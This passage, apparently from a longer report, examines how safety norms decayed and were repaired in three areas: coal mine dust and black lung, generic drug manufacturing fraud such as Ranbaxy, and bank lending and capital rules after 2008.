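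The miners X-rayed were not a random sample, because taking part is voluntary and only 30 to 40 per cent have done so in recent decades. Miners who already feel short of breath may be keener to have an X-ray, which would push the rate up. But this would explain the whole increase since 2013–17 only if sick miners were now almost twice as likely as healthy ones to attend, and had not been more likely before. Miners who become too ill to work also drop out of the figures, which pushes the rate down. Blackley and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that such selection did not affect the trend, and they think the programme probably understates the disease.

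Evidence from outside the programme also points to a large increase. The Stone Mountain clinics in south-western Virginia diagnosed 2,400 new cases in five years. Most of their patients are retired or laid-off miners, many of them seeking compensation, so their case counts cannot be used to calculate a rate for the workforce.

The severe form of the disease followed a similar course. Its prevalence among veteran miners nationally fell from about 3.5 per cent in the mid-1970s to 0.5 per cent in the late 1990s. In central Appalachia, it had passed 5 per cent by 2015, the highest level on record, and was 4.5 per cent for 2013–17 as a whole.

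*Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners* (Myers, Blackley and colleagues, 2026), a larger NIOSH study, covered 30,319 underground miners whom the programme screened between 1991 and 2024. In central Appalachia, 182 of 14,284 miners (1.3 per cent) had the severe form, compared with 13 of 16,035 elsewhere (0.1 per cent). These rates are lower than those for veteran miners because the study included miners with any length of service. The severe form was still ten times as common in central Appalachia after adjustment for years underground.

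### Why the disease returned

The change began as companies in central Appalachia mined out the thickest coal seams. Some now work seams of 20 inches or less. If a cutting machine and its operator need 40 inches of height, a tenth of what the machine cuts in a 36-inch seam is rock, compared with half in a 20-inch seam. That rock typically contains quartz, the most common form of silica. This explanation is consistent with the study by Myers and colleagues, in which miners who had operated cutting machines had the severe form at three times the rate of other miners. The study did not measure the dust each miner breathed, so it could not test the link directly.

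Thinner seams could also raise miners' exposure to silica without anyone breaking the rules, so part of the relapse came from a rule that stayed the same while the work became more dangerous. If a mine's dust was 2 per cent silica, the limit of 2 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air allowed 40 micrograms of silica. If the dust was 10 per cent silica, the dust limit fell to 1 milligram, but this allowed 100 micrograms of silica.

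Longer shifts increased miners' exposure to dust. A miner who works 12 hours instead of 8 in the same air breathes in 50% more dust and has less time between shifts to clear it from the lungs. Until 2014, dust samples covered at most eight hours of a shift, so they missed the extra exposure.

Mine operators could also manipulate the dust samples, because they took many of them. An operator fitted a miner with a small pump that drew air through a filter, then sent the filter to the regulator. The rules allowed sampling on days when production was only half its usual level, and an operator could lower the dust reading further by hanging the pump in clean air.

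Some mine operators cheated on dust samples. Peabody Coal, then the country's largest producer, pleaded guilty in 1991 to tampering with samples and paid a $500,000 fine. That year the Labor Department also accused the operators of more than 800 mines of tampering, because thousands of filters had oddly pale centres, but it failed to prove this in court. In 2018 a federal grand jury in Kentucky charged eight former officials of Armstrong Coal with conspiring to cheat on samples at two mines. Nobody knows how widespread the cheating was or how much disease it caused, but because of it, a record of compliant samples is weak evidence of clean air.

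Scarring takes years to show on an X-ray, so all this could continue for a long time before anyone saw the result. The National Mining Association, the main industry group, cites the same delay to argue that the new figures do not reflect present conditions. It also points out that mines have met the silica limit in more than 90 per cent of samples over the past decade, and in 97 per cent last year.

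The association has a point about veterans. A miner with 25 years underground in the early 2020s had usually started by 2000, well before regulators last tightened the dust limit. But NIOSH found that miners with as few as 15 years underground had higher rates of black lung than at any time in nearly 40 years. Many of them would have started after 2000, when dust limits had been in force for three decades. The compliance figures are also less reassuring than they look, because the limit is twice the level that NIOSH recommended in 1974. Although compliance was high, journalists at Kentucky Public Radio and Public Health Watch counted more than 5,000 samples since 2014 that exceeded the limit.

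### Attempts at repair

In 2014 MSHA lowered the dust limit from 2 milligrams to 1.5, effective in 2016. Operators had to sample the whole shift, at 80 per cent or more of normal production, and use monitors that show miners their exposure as they work. These changes dealt with several known weaknesses in sampling but left the silica limit at 100 micrograms.

Ten years later MSHA set a separate silica limit of 50 micrograms, averaged over eight hours, for every kind of mine. Exceeding it would now be a violation in itself, and the operator would have to correct it. Perkins and colleagues put the projected cost to the coal industry at $8.2 million a year, or about $130 per miner at 2025 employment levels.

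Coal operators were supposed to comply from 14 April 2025, but the rule never took effect and the older limits still apply. MSHA first announced a four-month delay. KFF Health News' *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung* reports that the agency cited technical reasons and layoffs at NIOSH, which had also halted the X-ray programme. Then, on 11 April, a federal appeals court suspended the rule while it considered an industry challenge. The administration did not oppose the suspension, and MSHA promised in its *Notice to Stakeholders* to pause enforcement until the litigation ends.

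Operators objected mainly to how the new limit would be enforced. *White House completes review of black lung dust rule* (Northey and Bogardus, 2026) reports that the trade association for sand, gravel and stone companies, which asked the court for the suspension, objected that companies could not count respirators toward compliance. The National Mining Association also wants miners to be allowed to keep working in respirators when ventilation and water sprays do not control the dust, as workers in other industries do. Miners reply that respirators clog, are too hot and make it hard to hear and speak in a dangerous place. Federal mining law also requires operators to keep the air itself clean enough for a miner to work a whole career without getting black lung.

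On 10 November 2026 MSHA proposed a replacement for its 2024 silica dust rule. It keeps the 50-microgram limit, along with a lower "action level" of 25. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026), MSHA called the changes risk-based, said they would protect miners better, and gave the court's suspension as one reason for writing a new rule. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published.

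Miners' groups see the proposal as a retreat. The United Mine Workers said that most of the changes "pander to the industry". *MSHA Silica Proposal* (Barab, 2026), a hostile account by a former deputy head of the federal workplace safety agency, describes the most important details. MSHA would allow a 21 per cent margin for error, so a mine would not be in violation until a sample exceeded about 60 micrograms. Operators could make more use of respirators. MSHA could cite a mine for exceeding the limit only on the basis of samples taken by MSHA's own inspectors.

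The ordinary justification for a margin for error is that it avoids penalising a mine because of an imprecise measurement. Even 60 micrograms would be much stricter than the 100 now in force. Relying on inspectors' samples also has some merit, given the history of cheating, because an operator has less reason to falsify a sample that cannot lead to a fine. The campaign group Appalachian Voices concedes that the arrangement could work if MSHA had enough money and staff, but argues that the administration has cut both (Radmacher, 2026, *Trump-Vance admin's proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections*).

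Inspectors come too rarely to catch intermittent overexposure reliably. Suppose a crew breathes too much silica on one shift in ten, and an inspector samples its air on four random shifts a year. The chance that all four samples miss the bad shifts is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The mine would escape citation in roughly two years out of three, even though a crew working 250 shifts a year would have 25 bad ones. The real chance of detection would be lower still if managers controlled dust more carefully when an inspector was present.

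### Sudden and delayed harm

The same agency enforces the rules on both accident prevention and dust, often at the same mines, and can fine operators for breaking either set. Yet the death rate from accidents has stayed low while black lung has returned to the levels of the 1970s. The presence of an outside enforcer therefore cannot explain the difference.

Black lung appears much later than the harm from an accident, and its cause is harder to trace. After a fatal accident, everyone knows within hours which mine it happened at, and investigators can usually establish who was in charge and what went wrong. Madsen's study suggests that that mine then becomes much more careful for a couple of years. A diagnosis of black lung comes decades into a career, by which time the miner may have worked for several companies. There is no single shift to investigate, and the managers who let the dust build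 up may have retired.

The company may no longer exist either. Coal operators pay into a federal fund that compensates sick miners when no company does, but the fund owes the Treasury more than $3 billion, partly because of bankruptcies. A company that saves money on dust control can therefore leave other companies and taxpayers to pay part of the cost of compensating its miners. It is less likely to escape the cost of an explosion, which stops production at once.

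Accidental deaths are also hard to hide, whereas regulators learn about dust from samples that an operator can manipulate and about disease from X-rays that miners can decline. Yet Mazurek, Dodd and colleagues, in *Coal Workers’ Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths*, counted 1,754 deaths associated with black lung from 2020 to 2023, or about 440 a year, compared with 8 deaths from coal mine accidents in 2025. Many of those who died with black lung had worked in earlier decades, when the industry was much larger, so the gap overstates the difference in risk for someone mining coal today. The risk to new miners will take a long time to measure, because someone who starts underground in 2026 will not enter NIOSH's figures for veteran miners until 2051.

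## Drug manufacturing and drug safety

Coal operators could cheat on dust limits because they took many of the samples themselves. Drug regulators similarly depend on the companies they regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug based largely on the manufacturer's own data, then trusts the manufacturer to make every later batch to the same standard.

### Good manufacturing practice

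Testing a pill usually destroys it, so a factory can test only a small sample of what it makes. Regulators therefore also require good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for controlling and recording each step of production. Its central safety norm is to write down what actually happened, including the tests that failed. An inspector needs honest records to trace a bad batch to its cause and to judge whether the untested pills are good.

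Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, describes a New Jersey contract laboratory that took accurate record-keeping seriously. Staff wrote results in black ink and auditors verified them in red. The laboratory banned correction fluid, never threw data away, and held an inspection whenever someone wanted to invalidate a test result.

All this costs money, and buyers cannot see it. The problem is worst for generics, which are copies of brand-name drugs no longer protected by patents. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, pointed out that two companies can make a drug to the same design in very different ways. One may have trained staff, well-kept equipment and good ingredients while the other has none of these, and virtually no one in the supply chain can tell their pills apart. When a generic doesn't work, the patient will often blame the illness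 rather than the drug.

Buyers therefore choose on price. Eban reports that once several companies sell a generic, its price drops to about 5 per cent of the brand-name price. A company that cuts corners saves money and loses few customers, because it benefits from the public's trust in generics as much as a careful company does. This matches the version of the earlier model in which firms follow the norm only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the cost of complying.

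Some evidence suggests that the market does not reward quality. *Poisoned Pills* (Clark-Joseph 2026) reports tests covering 25 drugs and 359 suppliers, in which 72 per cent of suppliers earned the best of three ratings and 15 per cent the worst. Price and quality were not correlated. Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure, which ran the tests and has a commercial interest in public worry about drug quality. But the lack of correlation is what one would expect if buyers cannot judge the quality of the drugs they buy.

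### The generic drug scandal of 1989

Until 1984, generic companies had no clear way to get FDA approval. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year let them skip most of the clinical trials that the original drug had gone through. Instead, they had to show that their version was bioequivalent, meaning it delivered the same drug into the bloodstream in about the same amount and at the same speed. Companies raced to get their copies approved, and some cheated by bribing FDA reviewers or faking the bioequivalence tests.

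By July 1989, a grand jury investigation had led to charges against three FDA employees and three company executives. Frank Young, the head of the FDA, told Congress that many generic companies had "exert[ed] tremendous pressure" on reviewers after 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* (1989). A co-founder of Par Pharmaceuticals admitted illegally paying reviewers, and the company recalled one drug because it had switched a sample during an FDA inspection.

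Other companies faked the bioequivalence test by submitting the brand-name drug as their own. They were bound to pass, because the laboratory was comparing the brand-name drug with itself. Vitarine admitted doing this with Dyazide, a blood pressure medicine. Bolar did it by emptying brand-name capsules into its own shells, as a former member of the FDA's generics office recalls in Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014).

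In 1982 staff at Pharmakinetics, a laboratory that tested drugs for other companies, suspected that tablets Bolar had submitted as its generic were really Mellaril, a brand-name psychiatric drug. The laboratory refused to run the study and wrote to Bolar, which sent new tablets that looked genuine. The FDA approved the drug and found the letter only seven years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. The FDA said that the product on sale was the real generic. But because the laboratory had told only Bolar about its suspicion, Bolar faced no consequences for the attempt. Investor's Business Daily (1992) later listed Pharmakinetics among eight companies with criminal convictions.

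Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992 in response. Its main tool is debarment, which shuts a company out of the approval process or a person out of the industry.

| Who | Grounds | Length of debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Federal felony over a generic drug application | 1 to 10 years, or permanent for a repeat within 10 years |
| Individual | Federal felony over drug approval or regulation | Permanent |
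| Either, at the FDA's discretion | Various lesser offences | Up to 5 years |

A debarred individual may not work in any capacity for a company that has an approved drug or is applying for one. The discretionary ban can also apply to senior managers who knew of a colleague's crime and failed to report it. A company can have its debarment lifted early, though usually not within the first year, if it has corrected the causes of the offence and audits show that its applications are free of fraud.

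The FDA also hired more reviewers and issued new ethics policies. Before approving a generic drug, it now required the company to make three large trial batches, undergo an inspection and have an independent company run the bioequivalence tests. Under a new integrity policy, the agency could stop reviewing a company's applications if it had reason to distrust the data.

Debarment is a much stronger deterrent than an ordinary fine because it takes away a company's future products or a person's career. The reforms seem to have worked best against bribery. Eban's detailed history of Ranbaxy, a later and larger scandal, describes fabricated data and brand-name drugs passed off as generics, but no bribed reviewers. The FDA still had to trust the data companies sent it, and in 2009 Gary Buehler, who had run its generics office for ten years, said the system "requires the ethical behavior of the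 applicant".

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drugmaker and the first foreign generics manufacturer to sell in the United States. In August 2004 its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that the World Health Organization had found identical results for different patients in tests of the company's AIDS drugs, which suggested that the data were invented. Kumar asked an engineer named Dinesh Thakur to find out how widespread the problem was.

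Thakur's team found enough for a first report in ten days. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products it had won approval for in Brazil since 2000. Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated data on more than 200 products in over 40 countries, and proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and telling regulators. The directors did not support him, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April.

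Ranbaxy also got round the safeguards introduced after the 1989 scandal. For some US applications, it tested small research batches, which were cheaper and easier to control, and told the FDA they were the large trial batches that the rules required. Forging documents had become routine, but the people responsible hid what they were doing, as others had at Upper Big Branch, so normalization of deviance only partly describes their conduct.

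In August 2005 Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name and got no reply, so he wrote directly to the FDA's commissioner. The agency found him credible and in October requested urgent inspections of Ranbaxy's factories. It gave the company almost three months' notice, as was standard for foreign inspections. In January Thakur warned the FDA that Ranbaxy's senior managers were camped at two plants, producing documents for the inspectors to find.

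In February 2006, inspectors found that the Paonta Sahib plant routinely discarded raw data, ignored patients' complaints and kept unlabelled samples in the chambers where it was supposed to test how long drugs lasted. An attempted cover-up failed mainly because the inspectors had inside information about where to look. Fourteen months earlier, inspectors without such information had passed the same plant.

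The FDA's sanctions came slowly:

- In mid-2006 it stopped considering new applications for drugs from Paonta Sahib, but Ranbaxy could go on selling the drugs it already made there.
- In September 2008 it restricted imports of 30 Ranbaxy products. It had approved 11 of them after Thakur first made contact.
- In February 2009 it applied its integrity policy to Paonta Sahib, so the company now had to prove that its data were honest.
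- In January 2012 the Justice Department announced a court-enforced agreement that barred drugs from several plants until Ranbaxy could verify their quality, and required independent audits.

On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies that included selling adulterated drugs and lying to the government. It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received more than $48 million under a law that rewards whistleblowers.

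This was the largest such settlement a generic company had ever made, but it was less than Ranbaxy's sales of a single drug over six months. In November 2011, with the investigation still open, the FDA had let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, the cholesterol drug, from a US factory that was not under suspicion. The company sold $600 million of it in the first six months, though that figure is revenue, not profit. Prosecutors charged no executives, so nobody at Ranbaxy faced the permanent ban that the 1992 law imposes on individuals after a felony conviction.

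Evidence of a lasting recovery is hard to find. The FDA posted staff in India and inspected foreign plants more often. But according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*, the agency later used the Ranbaxy agreement again after finding problems at the Mohali plant, by then owned by another Indian company, Sun. An article by the physicians Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann, which Clark-Joseph submitted to the Senate, describes worse findings elsewhere. In 2023, inspectors reported that employees of Intas Pharmaceuticals in India had poured acid on quality records to make them unreadable. In 2025, they found that workers at a Hetero plant had destroyed manufacturing documents. These cases involve the same norm of honest record-keeping that Ranbaxy broke, though they don't show how common such conduct is.

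The Intas case also shows why the FDA hesitates to punish drug companies. The plant was one of only two that supplied the United States with cisplatin, an important cancer drug, and its failed inspection set off a shortage that lasted months. Schulman and Kellermann trace the agency's caution to 2008, when regulators linked 238 American deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from China. The FDA became stricter with foreign plants, but shortages of more than 200 medicines followed, and the agency began to prioritize avoiding shortages. It sometimes let companies ship scarce drugs from factories it had otherwise banned. A manufacturer that patients cannot do without can reasonably expect a lighter penalty, which weakens the threat of punishment where a failure would do the most harm.

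### Decay between inspections

Fraud on Ranbaxy's scale is extreme, and most lapses in drug factories are probably more like the drift that Rasmussen described. Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen looked for such drift in FDA inspection records for plants around the world. In *Decay, shock, and renewal* (2012), they found that plants generally tended to follow quality routines less closely over time, though some slipped much faster than others, and that an FDA inspection halted the decline.

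Their statistical model used the logarithm of the time since a plant's last inspection. In such a model, each doubling of that time is equally harmful, so going from one year to two without an inspection matters as much as going from two years to four. If that is right, much of the decay happens soon after an inspection, and frequent inspections prevent more of it than one would expect from their number. The researchers corrected one of the model's estimates in a 2019 *Erratum*.

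Anand blamed complacency, saying that workers who repeat a routine get used to it and start skipping steps instead of getting better at it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, he added that the FDA did not need to visit every month and that companies could do more of the checking themselves. That advice suits a company that wants to find its own lapses, but at Ranbaxy an internal check found the problem in ten days and the board did nothing about it.

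The study also found that mergers seemed to make the decay worse, while acquisitions seemed to stop it. According to Anand, a merger distracts people, who worry about their jobs and argue over whose methods will survive. In an acquisition, a healthier company usually takes over a weaker one and brings better quality controls. Ranbaxy was an exception, at least at first. The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo agreed to buy it in June 2008. That October, staff bought boxes of a competitor's acne drug, and a senior regulatory executive later carried them to India in a suitcase while Ranbaxy was retesting its own version. When a company lawyer reported this, top US executives said to drop the matter.

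Inspection results measure whether a plant follows its procedures, and a plant can follow good procedures and still make a bad batch, or the reverse. The study is still encouraging, because inspections seem to restore some caution in drug plants on a schedule, without anyone being harmed first. In coal mines, most of the bursts of caution that researchers measured came after someone had died.

### Learning and forgetting after a drug error

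In a 2015 study of 146 drug companies, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler looked at what companies do after a serious error. They drew their theory from NASA's two Shuttle accidents and tested it on companies that had introduced drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. They counted it as a serious error if a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, if the FDA refused to approve one of its new drugs, or if the FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, to a drug's label.

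*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* describes a cycle in which the safety response to one error fades, leaving room for the activities that lead to the next error. The researchers could not observe what managers were paying attention to, so they treated patent applications as a sign of attention to innovation, and drug testing and articles connected with new clinical trials as signs of attention to safety.

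It is less clear how fast the response faded. The researchers say caution declined "over time", and the UT Austin News report on their findings gives no number of years. The sample covers eight years, so the rise and at least part of the decline probably took less than that. Madsen's estimate for coal mines was about five years.

Polidoro argues that companies swing between safety and other goals because they cannot concentrate fully on both, and says that no data point in the sample contradicted this. The researchers say companies forget about safety because of staff turnover, complacency after a quiet period, reorganisation, new leadership and pressure from investors. The media, campaigners and government agencies push companies back towards safety, mainly after a disaster.

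The changes in these measures could have other explanations. A company that has just withdrawn a profitable drug may file fewer patents because it has less money. The FDA may have ordered some of the extra testing, in which case it would end once the company met the FDA's demands, whether or not managers had forgotten anything. The errors in the study also mostly concerned what a drug does to patients, not how well a factory made it, so the study provides little evidence about conditions in the plants that Anand and colleagues examined. Together the two studies make a fairly good case that attention to safety fades in this industry, but only Anand's identifies a routine event that restores it.

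### Indian-made and American-made generics

By 2013 more than 80 per cent of the active ingredients in American drugs came from abroad, as did 40 per cent of finished pills and capsules. The best evidence on whether patients are worse off comes from In Joon Noh, John Gray, George Ball and colleagues. The FDA treats the location of a drug's factory as confidential, so they worked it out from the plant codes on drug labels. They compared reports of serious harm, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, for generics with the same active ingredient, form and method of administration.

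The study covered 2,443 generics. Those made in India had 54 per cent more reported serious adverse events than their American-made equivalents, according to ScienceAlert. Older drugs accounted for the difference. They are usually the cheapest and have the thinnest profit margins, so their manufacturers have the most reason to save money on quality. Gray warned in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India* against judging all Indian manufacturers by the result, since both countries have good and bad ones.

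A report of an adverse event does not prove that the drug caused it, and people report only some of the harm that occurs. Ball argues that these flaws should affect all manufacturers at random, so they could not produce a gap this large. That is plausible but not certain. If, for example, hospitals or pharmacies that serve sicker patients bought more of the cheapest versions, Indian-made drugs would look worse than they are. But the effect is concentrated in older drugs, which is harder to explain that way and is what one would expect if price pressure was eroding quality.

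### Announced and unannounced inspections

Part of the difference may come from how the FDA inspects. It usually arrives at American plants without warning, but it has given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). There were practical reasons for the notice, since inspectors need visas and travel plans. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) reported that the FDA had not inspected 61 per cent of foreign plants in the previous five years, though Covid-19 had stopped most travel for part of that time. If routines decay as Anand and colleagues found, an FDA visit might have halted the decay, but most foreign plants had gone a long time without one.

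The FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025), the trial had included 114 inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced).

Ball and colleagues compared unannounced inspections of Indian plants in the trial with earlier, announced inspections of the same plants. Without notice, the odds of receiving the FDA's worst rating were nearly 250 per cent higher. If 10 per cent of announced inspections had ended in that rating, about 28 per cent of unannounced ones would have. Because the plants were the same, the increase can't simply reflect surprise visits to worse factories. Some of it could be real decay, since the unannounced inspections came later, often after the long gap caused by the pandemic. But much of it probably comes from problems that managers would have hidden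 with more time, as Ranbaxy's managers tried to do in 2006.

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants generally. It was then carrying out about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, counting food and other products as well as drugs. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign plants received advance warning. The agency also promised inspectors clearer rules on refusing hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspected.

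The FDA has partly followed through. It made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. In July 2026 it also proposed a rule to expose foreign plants that make raw materials for drugs but escape its oversight, Hagstrom and Mizell (2026) reported in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories*.

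At the same time, the FDA has lost many staff. Bilodeau (2026) reported in November, in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure in 2025. When the FDA announced wider use of surprise inspections in 2025, unnamed officials were already saying that the staff cuts made it harder for inspection teams to keep up. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that foreign food inspections fell that year to their lowest level since 2011, outside the pandemic. Drug inspections may not have fallen in the same way, and the increase in surprise visits to India and China suggests that the FDA has protected at least some of them. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) set out plans to reorganise its inspection work, and it is too early to judge the result.

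Ball has proposed printing a quality rating and the country of manufacture on drug labels, a remedy that depends less on inspectors. In experiments with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, he and his colleagues found that people preferred American-made drugs when they saw only the country. When they also saw a rating, they preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. Choices in an experiment may differ from what people or their insurers will pay for. But Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, already requires independent testing of some of the generics it buys. Ball thinks the FDA could turn its existing quality risk scores for drug factories into public ratings.

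## Bank lending standards and capital after 2008

Investors who bought American mortgages before 2008 could see a borrower's credit score, but not whether the lender had checked that the borrower earned enough to repay. That check was one of two safety norms that the financial crisis showed to be weak.

The other is holding enough capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors or other lenders. Suppose a bank makes $100 of loans with $95 of borrowed money and $5 of capital. If the loans lose $6 of their value, the bank can no longer repay everyone it owes. With $12 of capital it could, and only the shareholders would lose money. But a profit of $1 is a 20 per cent return on $5 and only about 8 per cent on $12, so shareholders usually want the bank to hold less. A bank's failure can also harm similar banks, because their depositors may pull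 their money out.

### Lending just above and below a credit score of 620

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. In securitisation, the lender sells the loan to a firm that pools it with thousands of others and sells investors shares of the payments. Suppose, hypothetically, that checking an applicant's income costs $500 and reduces the expected loss from default by $1,200. A lender that keeps the loan gains $700 by checking, while one that can sell it for the same price whether or not it checks loses $500.

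*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examines whether lenders checked subprime borrowers, who had weak credit, less carefully when their loans were easier to sell. As a rule of thumb, investors were wary of borrowers with credit scores below 620. A loan to someone who scored 621 was therefore easier to sell than a loan to someone who scored 619, even though the two borrowers were almost equally risky. If lenders had checked borrowers on both sides of the cutoff equally well, the two groups should have defaulted at about the same rate.

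Loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often than loans to those just below it. The gap appeared only in loans where a lender could have learned something important by asking questions, mainly those for which borrowers supplied little proof of income. The researchers concluded that securitisation had made subprime lenders less careful.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders behaved differently above and below a credit score of 620 but dispute the reason, tracing the cutoff to guidelines that told lenders how to assess applicants. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers, had published research in the 1990s showing that about half of defaults came from borrowers below 620. A lender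 following such guidelines would look harder at an applicant with a score of 619 whether or not it planned to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman also found that lenders changed their checks at cutoffs where the chance of a sale did not change.

According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and his co-authors replied that this test wrongly mixed loans sold to private firms with loans sold to Fannie and Freddie, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) again found an effect in subprime loans with little documentation, using both the share of loans that lenders sold and how quickly they sold them.

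The cutoff evidence alone cannot settle the dispute, because both theories predict more defaults just above 620. Securitisation in general is unlikely to have lowered lending standards, since lenders were already selling 65 per cent of new mortgages by value in 1993, compared with 68 per cent in 2006. It more plausibly did harm in the part of the market where private firms bought risky loans with little paperwork.

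Rising house prices also hid the damage. Borrowers who could not keep up could sell the house at a profit or take out a bigger loan, so in 2006 only about 2 per cent of the home loans held by US banks were behind on payments. Lenders could treat this low rate as proof that the old checks were unnecessary, much as NASA had treated each safe return of the Shuttle as proof that a burned O-ring was acceptable. When prices fell, the share of loans behind on payments rose, reaching about 11 per cent by early 2010.

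### New rules for mortgages and capital

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. According to PBS's *Dodd-Frank Law at 1* (2011), some people called it the biggest overhaul of Wall Street since the Great Depression, some thought it would stifle business, and others thought it let the largest institutions keep gambling.

For mortgages, the law's main remedy is the ability-to-repay rule, which took effect in January 2014. A lender must verify an applicant's income or assets from documents such as tax or payroll records, and weigh them against the applicant's debts. A borrower can sue a lender that skips this step, and can use the failure as a defence against foreclosure even after the lender has sold the loan. Buyers of loans therefore have a reason to confirm that the lender complied, and enforcement does not depend entirely on inspectors. Lenders get legal protection for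 "qualified mortgages", which cannot have features such as a debt that grows over time.

A second remedy fared worse. Dodd-Frank required firms that package loans for investors to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that they would share in any losses. In 2014 regulators exempted all qualified mortgages, which made up most of the market.

Regulators from the main financial centres agreed new capital standards, called Basel III, in 2010. The standards require a bank to hold common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts a business loan in full but a government bond for little or nothing. The minimum ratio rose from 2 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Banks must also hold a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and the largest banks must hold more still.

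The United States added annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used the result to set the size of each bank's capital buffer. If the test shows a bank's capital ratio falling by 4 percentage points, for example, the bank must hold roughly 4 per cent on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum.

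According to the Federal Reserve, the capital ratio at the large banks in its tests rose from 5.5 per cent in early 2009 to 12.5 per cent in early 2017, and was about 13 per cent at the end of 2024. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because heavy losses had lowered the 2009 figure. But banks did not return to low capital levels once profits recovered, and the rules are the obvious reason.

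Loan quality also recovered, though the ability-to-repay rule explains less of this recovery. Lenders had already become strict by 2009, years before the rule, because investors stopped buying subprime loans. By 2024 fewer than 2 per cent of home loans at banks were behind on payments, but that is no better than in 2006, so it is little evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from 2020 to 2022, when house prices again rose very fast. Loans with no check on income did not return on a large scale, even though the conditions that had once made them look safe had returned.

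### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank had applied its stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Fed eased its rules for these banks in 2019 under Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision. One beneficiary was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology companies and grew to about $200 billion in assets.

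SVB failed because of bond losses and a run on its deposits, not because borrowers could not repay. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, mostly government-backed, which were very unlikely to default but lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that on 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March, and the government protected all its depositors, including those with more than the usual insured limit of $250,000.

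A few months before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) reported a common equity ratio of about 12 per cent, roughly the average for large banks. The rules let a bank of its size leave unrealised losses on bonds out of that figure, and counting all of them would have wiped out its capital. A high capital ratio can therefore be misleading in the same way as a low count of reported injuries in a mine.

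The Fed's supervisors had noticed many of SVB's problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. As at Upper Big Branch, officials documented one fault after another without imposing consequences serious enough to make managers stop.

In its review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did see. KQED reported that Michael Barr, who had succeeded Quarles and led the review, added that the 2019 changes and a shift towards less assertive supervision had let problems fester. The Fed wrote that the old rules "would likely have bolstered the resilience" of SVB, as quoted in Reg Report's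 *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), but it did not say they would have saved the bank.

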